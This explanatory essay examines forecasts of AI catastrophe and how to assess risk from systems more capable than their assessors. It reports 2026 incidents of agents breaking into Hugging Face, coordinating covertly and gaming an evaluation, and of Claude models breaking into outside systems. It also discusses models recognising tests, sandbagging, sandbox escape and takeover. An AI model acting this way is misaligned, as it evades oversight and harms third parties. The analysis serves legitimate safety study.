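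The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a second source, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which takes the median of forecasts by four leading AI models. The table compares the two sources' forecasts of a catastrophe caused by AI.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, assuming slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
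| LEAP experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, assuming rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

LEAP's experts put the probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 10%, and AIRO put it at 19%. Experts in the 2022 tournament had put it at 20%, so the experts' figure halved even though AI had advanced faster than most of the tournament's experts expected. This does not mean that experts have become less worried, because LEAP and the tournament asked different people somewhat different questions, and a headline figure can depend heavily on who is on the panel.

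LEAP's scenarios also help show how much past underestimates of AI progress should matter. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, raising the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 50% would raise the chance of an AI catastrophe from 3.6% to 6%, based on the experts' figures for 2100. That increase is important, but badly wrong benchmark forecasts are not enough on their own to make a low estimate high.

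Estimates for a smaller disaster also depend heavily on what experts are asked to assume. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate among 46 experts was a 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median rose to 1.5% when they assumed that language models had gained several abilities, including matching a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

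AIRO's operators can repeat its forecasts as often as they like and see how the answers change as AI improves. Its lowest figures cover short periods: 0.01% for an AI catastrophe within twelve months and 0.04% for one from any cause. The four models' estimates for 2050 range from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models come from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and were probably trained on many of the same texts, including earlier human estimates, so their median should not count as four independent opinions.

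The institute takes AIRO seriously because in July 2026 an AI system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test of forecasting skill. It says only that this gives "some basis" for thinking that AI forecasting may now be the best available. AI forecasters are improving. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that leading models gain about 0.9 points per question each month in Metaculus tournaments.

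There is less evidence that forecasters do well where trends break. The closest test in ForecastBench is its set of prediction-market questions, which often concern new, one-off events. *The copier line* compares forecasters' scores on these questions with the score from copying the market price. After allowing for its 527 comparisons, it found no forecaster that was clearly better than copying, though one AI system and the superforecasters' median came close. A system that copies prices relies on other people's judgement, and human extinction has no useful market price to copy because nobody could collect the winnings.

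Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the test uses only yes-or-no questions and omits the benefits of superforecasters working in teams. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the comparison, but its complaint that the human scores date from a single exercise in July 2024 is fair. None of these disputes affects AIRO's main limitation, which is that ForecastBench's questions resolve, while questions about global catastrophe hopefully will not.

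### The argument that these numbers have no basis

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, writes that the term, short for "probability of doom", suddenly became mainstream in 2026 after a senior safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore these probabilities. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

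- **Past cases.** An insurer can use the accidents of similar drivers. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are too unlike a loss of control over AI to serve the same purpose.
- **A theory.** Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones, and use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.
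- **A record of good judgement.** A forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announced an alien landing would not convince anyone, because skill at one task may not carry over to the other.

They add that it could take about 100 million forecasts to detect, using the logarithmic score, a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1%. That calculation compares people who answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, about 100,000 forecasts would be enough, but no tournament is nearly that large either.

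They also give reasons to expect overestimates. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They think the logarithmic score encourages people to report the upper end of their range, because its penalty is unlimited when someone gives a probability of zero to an event that then happens.

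The point about scoring is weaker than the others. Suppose a forecaster thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. The forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.34%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the middle value, 0.01%, may be closer to what people mean by a belief. But if the forecaster is right about the three possibilities, such events will happen about 0.34% of the time, so the average is the calibrated answer.

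### Replies from Karger and Tetlock

Karger accepts that the numbers may be far too high or too low, and warns against assuming that the truth lies between the superforecasters and the experts. He defends the numbers on the grounds that policymakers already rely on unstated forecasts. A legislator who holds hearings on AI and extinction must think the risk is large enough to matter. A published figure lets others see that belief and argue with it, much as central banks track inflation expectations.

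Karger recommends using the disagreement between superforecasters and experts to test conclusions. If a conclusion changes when the estimated probability goes from 0.3% to 3%, he says, nobody should be confident in it. The economist Matt Clancy, for example, studied whether faster scientific progress is worth its dangers and found that the answer depended heavily on whether he used the superforecasters' figures or the experts'.

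Philip Tetlock had conceded much of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism before they made it. In 2022 he, Karger and colleagues argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and good substitutes for the long-run outcome are hard to find. But Tetlock also asked Taleb's group how anyone can recognise a frivolous danger without judging its probability, and that question applies to Narayanan and Kapoor too. They observe that governments do not worry much about alien invasion. That is sensible, but it amounts to giving an unprecedented event a very low probability with no past cases to go on.

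*A case for nuanced risk assessment* answers them more directly, arguing that giving probabilities makes people accountable because others can see who is consistently right about AI progress. This is a good reason to publish forecasts of AI progress, but a weaker one for forecasts of catastrophe, because forecasters' accuracy in the tournament was unrelated to their views on long-run risk.

Taleb and colleagues object on practical grounds that, in their experience of risk and insurance, decision-makers are usually not well equipped to use probabilities. Khan's 15% is some evidence for this.

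### Whether the objection also counts against low numbers

Without relevant past cases, a theory or tested forecasting skill, an estimate of 0.01% is as unsupported as one of 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out possible underestimates because they find the reasons to expect them less persuasive than the reasons to expect overestimates, and because they think anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom on the basis of a high estimate has to justify it. That principle is reasonable, but it is not evidence that the risk is low. By the same principle, a company that exposes other people to danger on the basis of a low estimate has to justify doing so.

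They also say that if we trust any of the tournament's numbers, we should trust the superforecasters', because earlier research found that forecasting experts outperform specialists. A check a year later found that the two groups were about equally accurate, though the superforecasters were less accurate on AI.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz similarly argues in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that predictions about AI catastrophe vary so much because nobody has a clue, yet she considers the superforecasters probably closer to the truth. Some of the variation she cites comes from comparing different questions. One group gave 30.5% for AI killing most of humanity by 2200, while the superforecasters' 2.1% was for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100. And if wide disagreement shows that forecasters know very little, it gives no reason to prefer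 their lowest number.

The objection does not apply to every low estimate. Geology, astronomy and the survival of our own and other species independently support the tournament's estimate of 1 in 25,000 for extinction from natural causes. An estimate of 1 in 25,000 for extinction from AI would need comparable independent evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader replied that such policies should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also say in their essay that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Their argument doesn't support this claim, because it too is a judgement about the probability of an unprecedented event.

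## Judging the risk from a system more capable than its assessors

Unlike a reactor, an AI system that plans better than the people assessing it might search for a failure they left off their list, find it and use it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI much more capable than people would kill everyone. Their case includes a general argument about lists of pathways, which someone can accept while rejecting their conclusion.

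### The argument from superior strategists

A novice who plays chess against a strong program cannot predict its moves but can confidently predict that it will win. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, explains why the moves are unpredictable. Anyone who could exactly predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, could play at least as well by copying them.

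Chess ratings show how different the two predictions are. Under the Elo system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a lead of 1,200 points, the expected score is 0.999. If the novice had a one in three chance of guessing each of the program's next 40 moves, the chance of guessing them all would be about 1 in 10¹⁹.

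Applied to the risk of catastrophe, the argument runs as follows.

1. A system that plans better than its assessors can find ways to reach a goal that they did not list.
2. The pathways on their list therefore do not limit what the system can do.
3. A very low probability of catastrophe must therefore rest on the system's aims, its incapacity or outside limits.

Support from aims is evidence that the system would neither seek a catastrophe nor carelessly cause one. Support from incapacity is evidence that it could not cause one even if it tried. Outside limits are physical facts or safeguards that would stop the system whatever it tried.

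Yudkowsky calls a system "cognitively uncontainable" when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. Whether a system is uncontainable depends on the setting. A novice cannot contain a chess program's play on the board, but knows that the program will not reach out and knock the board over. People can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so even a perfect opponent can only draw against them. Yudkowsky adds that this limit no longer holds if the computer can affect anything outside the game.

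In the strong form of uncontainability, the system's plans rely on facts that people do not know, so they would not look like solutions even to someone who saw them in advance. A person from the 11th century could understand cooling a house with river water, but would not see from a sketch of an air conditioner that it would work. Assessors could not find such a plan by searching longer, just as nobody in 1850 could have included nuclear war in a list of possible catastrophes.

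A system can also surprise people without being more capable than they are. Yudkowsky points out that it may search among options that people find hard to consider, and still perform worse than they do overall. The claim that assessors will miss some of its options is therefore the part of the argument least likely to be wrong. Engineers have missed pathways to failure even in machines that do not search for options.

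### What the chess example leaves out

The novice's confidence about the result depends on facts that may have no counterpart outside chess. The rules are fixed, both sides start with the same pieces, and everyone knows the program is playing to win. Elo ratings come from large numbers of past games, but nobody has a record of contests between humanity and a more capable system.

A more capable AI system might still lose to people, who now control nearly all the world's factories, weapons and power stations, just as a strong chess player who starts without a queen can lose to a much weaker one. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, replies that AI systems could have advantages in hacking, persuasion, robotics and weapons design. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, also argues that switching them off would be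 harder than it sounds. These are reasons to doubt that people would win, but they depend on judgements about particular advantages and do not follow from the chess example.

The system's aim matters even more than the rules. A patient cannot predict every cut a surgeon will make, but still expects to benefit because the surgeon is skilled and wants the operation to succeed. If a system had good aims, its superior planning would be a reason to expect a good result. Unpredictable methods lead to catastrophe only if the system seeks harm or is careless about causing it.

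Proponents reply that a system could do great damage while pursuing an ordinary goal, without being hostile. Christiano argues that current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

Other people are optimistic because of how developers train language models. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a conversation at Harvard in which the physicist Greg Kestin made such a case to Soares. Because these models learn from human writing, they may be better than other kinds of AI at interpreting human goals. That would make a disaster caused by misunderstanding less likely, but a system can understand people's goals without sharing them, as a con artist does.

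Greater intelligence might also bring diminishing returns. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identifies the key issue as the return a system gets from using its intelligence to improve itself. If each round of improvement adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds twice the first round's, but it grows without limit if each round adds at least as much as the one before.

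Physical limits can constrain even an AI that is a brilliant strategist. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two long-standing critics of predictions of environmental catastrophe, discusses a 2025 study in which RAND researchers tried to rule out ways AI might cause human extinction. They ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few working warheads to kill everyone. But such a war could still kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people, so this limit does not rule out the death of a tenth of humanity. The two critics also ask why an AI that could secretly take over factories, as another RAND scenario assumed, could not build more warheads.

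Even if all these objections fail, the argument doesn't give a probability. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast as they can. Carlsmith estimated just over 10% for a narrower question, and the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gave 5% for an AI catastrophe by 2100. All of them could accept the argument about unlisted pathways and still disagree about aims, capability and limits.

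Hearing the argument can still raise people's estimates. At the Harvard event, 89 audience members chose a range for the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies were largely free to develop it. The median answer rose from 40–60% before the event to 60–80% about an hour later. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The audience had chosen to attend and included very few experts, so the survey is better evidence that newcomers find the argument persuasive than that it is right.

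### Whether a danger without a pathway can be refuted

Writers in Breakthrough Journal want people who warn of catastrophe to set out the pathways to it, so that others can examine the assumptions behind them. This demand leads to a serious objection to the argument from superior strategists. Whenever a critic rules out one pathway, a proponent can reply that the system would find another. If that reply is always available, no investigation of pathways could be evidence against the danger.

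Proponents can answer that a chess novice can accept that a program will win without being able to name the winning moves. That is a fair answer if there is good evidence of the system's strength and aim. Without such evidence, people can use "it would find another way" to defend any frightening story against criticism, and Tetlock's question of how to recognise a frivolous danger remains unanswered.

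The argument itself can be tested, because evidence can count for or against each of its three supports. An assessor might show that a system fails at a step every pathway to catastrophe requires, or that a physical limit holds. The charge that the argument is untestable is harder to answer when proponents dismiss good behaviour as a disguise. They have some reason to be suspicious. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's models sometimes recognised that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour.

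Suppose an assessor thinks a system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a safe system passes a certain test 95% of the time. The table shows how the test result should change the assessor's estimate.

| How often a dangerous system passes | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, because it does not recognise the test | 3.4% | 61% |
| 90%, because it usually recognises the test | 9.5% | 18% |

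If dangerous systems nearly always recognise the test and so pass it, a pass is little evidence of safety, and a failure is also much weaker evidence of danger. Anyone who gives no weight to good results therefore cannot treat every bad result in the same test as decisive.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been evaluating the agents' cybersecurity skills. The testing organisation METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

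Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also broken into real outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases, all in tests built by the same partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

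Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of model activity, in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. It then ran an automatic scan of 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out, and found no other incident as serious. These few incidents can look common or extremely rare, depending on which transcripts we count.

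| Transcripts counted | Incidents found | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 141,000 in the first search | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 9.2 million that Claude reviewed | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 481 million in the wider search | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The lowest rate is the least relevant to how Claude behaves when it has an opportunity to break into something, because most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access.

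Breakthrough Journal attributes the Hugging Face break-in to training that had rewarded undetected cheating. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and huge computing budgets, confined them poorly and switched off its usual safeguards. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an anniversary post about the book of that name, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares) and Sabien (2026) stress that groups of agents coordinated to cheat and acquire resources. Christiano thinks the break-in went almost as an attempted takeover would. In his view, the main differences were that the agents lacked the ambition to take over completely and did not see people as obstacles to overcome.

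These accounts are largely compatible, since the critics explain why the agents behaved as they did and the proponents ask what such behaviour could lead to. Misconfiguration explains why Claude could reach real systems, but not why it carried on despite signs that they were real. According to a critic quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic at first told Congress that the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, but later retreated from this.

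The incidents are good evidence that AI agents can use routes their developers did not intend, and that they can do harm without seeking it. They are much weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe, because nobody died and breaking into a company's computers is far easier than killing a tenth of humanity.

### What earlier assessments had listed

Several assessments before July 2026 had listed dangers of this general kind. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered autonomous actions by misaligned models, whose aims or reasoning depart from what their developers intend. They rated the risk that such actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as very low but not fully negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic meant this rating to also cover some future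 models.

The warnings became more specific in 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* describes Anthropic's February assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which recorded that the model had sent unauthorised emails and aggressively collected login credentials. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and judged that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents operate without the company's permission. In a June progress report, METR (2026) gave breaking out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, as one example of agents overstepping their instructions.

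Anthropic's August assessment uses eight pathways to catastrophe, which Mowshowitz recognised from earlier reports. They include a model copying itself out of the company, running a persistent rogue deployment and undermining research at other AI developers. The list does not include the specific event that occurred, in which an agent broke into another company to learn how its evaluator scored a test. As with Three Mile Island, whether the assessors had foreseen the event depends on how broadly we read the pathways they listed.

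Assessors can also lack relevant evidence about a model's behaviour even after the behaviour has occurred. One of Anthropic's incidents was a break-in in January 2026 involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In February the company rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible", and it did not discover the break-in until August. The break-in does not prove that the rating was wrong, because the rating concerned catastrophe, but it was relevant evidence that the assessors did not have.

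Anthropic has since become more cautious about its wording and its ratings. Three days after publishing the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) in April, it clarified that some paragraphs covered only failures like those it had found in its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks. In August it raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents, and applied the higher rating to February as well.

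### METR's review of a low estimate

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the case for the "low" rating as a series of claims. The table groups the main claims by the support they give that rating.

| Anthropic's claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly | Incapacity |
| Known misalignment would do little harm, and severe hidden misalignment is unlikely or would do little harm | Aims |
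| If misalignment did threaten a catastrophe, safeguards would probably or fairly probably reduce the harm | Outside limits |
| The analysis of threats is sufficient | Completeness of the list |

The argument from superior strategists rejects the last claim. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the eight pathways a reasonable list of things that might go wrong but denies that ruling them out rules out everything else. He would give the list more weight if Anthropic had designed its safeguards without these pathways in mind and then tested them against the list.

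Even that test would provide only modest reassurance. If the eight pathways were a random sample of all those a model might use, and the safeguards blocked every one, the 95% upper limit on the share of pathways that the safeguards would miss would still be about 31%. A more capable system also would not choose its pathway at random, and might look for one that the safeguards miss.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's case that the risk was low. Their best guess was that it was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal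 a higher risk if it existed.

The reviewers had limited access and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but made no redactions. The reviewers say Anthropic's comments led to only minor changes and did not alter their conclusions. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

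METR thus accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected much of the support for it. This may not matter for a decision about the July models, since one good reason is enough for a low estimate. It matters a great deal for later models, because that reason is the models' incapacity, and developers are working to make models more capable.

### What happens to the estimate as capability grows

Splitting the probability of catastrophe into three factors shows the effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system would seek a catastrophe or carelessly risk one, and a 50% chance that outside limits would fail to stop a system capable of causing one. Suppose also that the chance that the system is capable enough starts at 1 in 10,000, and that the odds rise tenfold every six months. In the last column, capability grows twice as fast.

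| Chance that it is capable enough | Chance of catastrophe | Time at the original pace | Time at twice the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 | now | now |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 6 months | 3 months |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 1 in 11 | 1 in 220 | 18 months | 9 months |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 40 | 24 months | 12 months |

The estimate rises 5,000-fold even though the system's aims and the outside limits have not changed. It then levels off at 1 in 20, the product of the other two factors. After that, an assessor can justify a very low estimate only with much better evidence about aims or limits.

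The starting figures and the tenfold growth are invented, but some evidence supports the doubled pace. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. Across that range, the 24 months in the table would shrink to between 8 and 18. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with AI research and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from increasing.

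Outsiders cannot fully check these findings. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The article quotes a sceptic of rapid self-improvement who complained that the published account was "missing too much". A trend lasting about a year does not show how long it will continue, so diminishing returns could still slow progress.

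In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for the risk from automated research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI.

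The table is based on the assumption that capability grows smoothly, but Anthropic acknowledges that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and Mowshowitz expects them to. A system that understands the consequences of a failed attempt may not try until it is likely to succeed, just as a prisoner with one chance to escape does not make practice attempts. A long period without attempts would then be weak evidence about the next model. Extrapolations like those of Jones and colleagues, who predicted rare behaviours of models that stayed the same, would also be less reliable.

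Better alignment may not keep the risk down either. thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, repeats Anthropic's observation that its best-aligned model so far can also be the one whose alignment failures are most dangerous. If a new model fails half as often but its average failure does ten times as much harm, the expected harm is five times as large.

### Comparing the three supports

The evidence for a low estimate looks quite different depending on which support it relies on, and so does the effect of growing capability.

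| Support | Evidence needed | Effect of growing capability |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Good behaviour when the system cannot tell a test from real use, and a way to inspect its internal reasoning | The system recognises tests more easily |
| Incapacity | Failure at a necessary step despite full effort and good tools | The evidence goes out of date |
| Outside limits | A physical barrier, or safeguards that have survived determined attacks | Physical barriers may last, but safeguards weaken |

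Good aims would be the most valuable support, because they would make a system's abilities an advantage, but they are very hard to establish. By the 3/*n* rule, it would take about 3 billion disaster-free tests, in conditions that match real use, to show through tests alone that a system causes a disaster in at most 1 in a billion tasks. Inspecting a model's internal reasoning might provide evidence faster, but Anthropic says tools powerful enough for a full understanding may not exist yet.

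METR researcher Ajeya Cotra says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she adds that good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training taught models to do well on those tests. She therefore finds it hard to put a confident limit on the risk, even for the next few months.

Incapacity is the easiest support to test today. An assessor can give a system a task that every serious pathway requires and see whether the system fails. But Anthropic warns that a model might "sandbag", or deliberately perform below its ability, on human instructions or by its own choice. The tests must also cover groups of agents, because hundreds took part in the Hugging Face break-in, and one agent's failure does not show that hundreds working together would fail. A physical shortage of something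 all pathways need would be better evidence, though it would count as an outside limit rather than as incapacity.

Outside limits come closest to the cosmic-ray argument, which supported the LHC's safety without relying on a list of pathways to catastrophe. Nobody has found a comparable limit on the harm that a highly capable AI system could do. Most of the available limits are safeguards, such as isolation, monitoring and the power to switch a system off, and they work only if people use them properly. In Gioino (2026), *'We can't trust them completely'*, researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say that AI companies have often not deployed safeguards on models they use internally. Isolation also failed in Anthropic's incidents, because a mistake had left the models connected to the internet.

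An assessor can combine several grounds for thinking the risk is low, but this helps much less if they can fail together, as with the separate arguments for a collider's safety. Strong covert abilities could let a system hide its aims and capabilities and evade monitoring. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if its claim about covert abilities were false.

High estimates also depend on the system's aims, its incapacity and outside limits, because a catastrophe happens only if all three fail to prevent it. If their chances of failing are equal, each must be about 79% to give an overall probability of 50%. Someone who estimates 50% therefore has to show that all three are weak. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 can rely on just one of them, but requires showing that it would fail no more than once in 10,000 cases.
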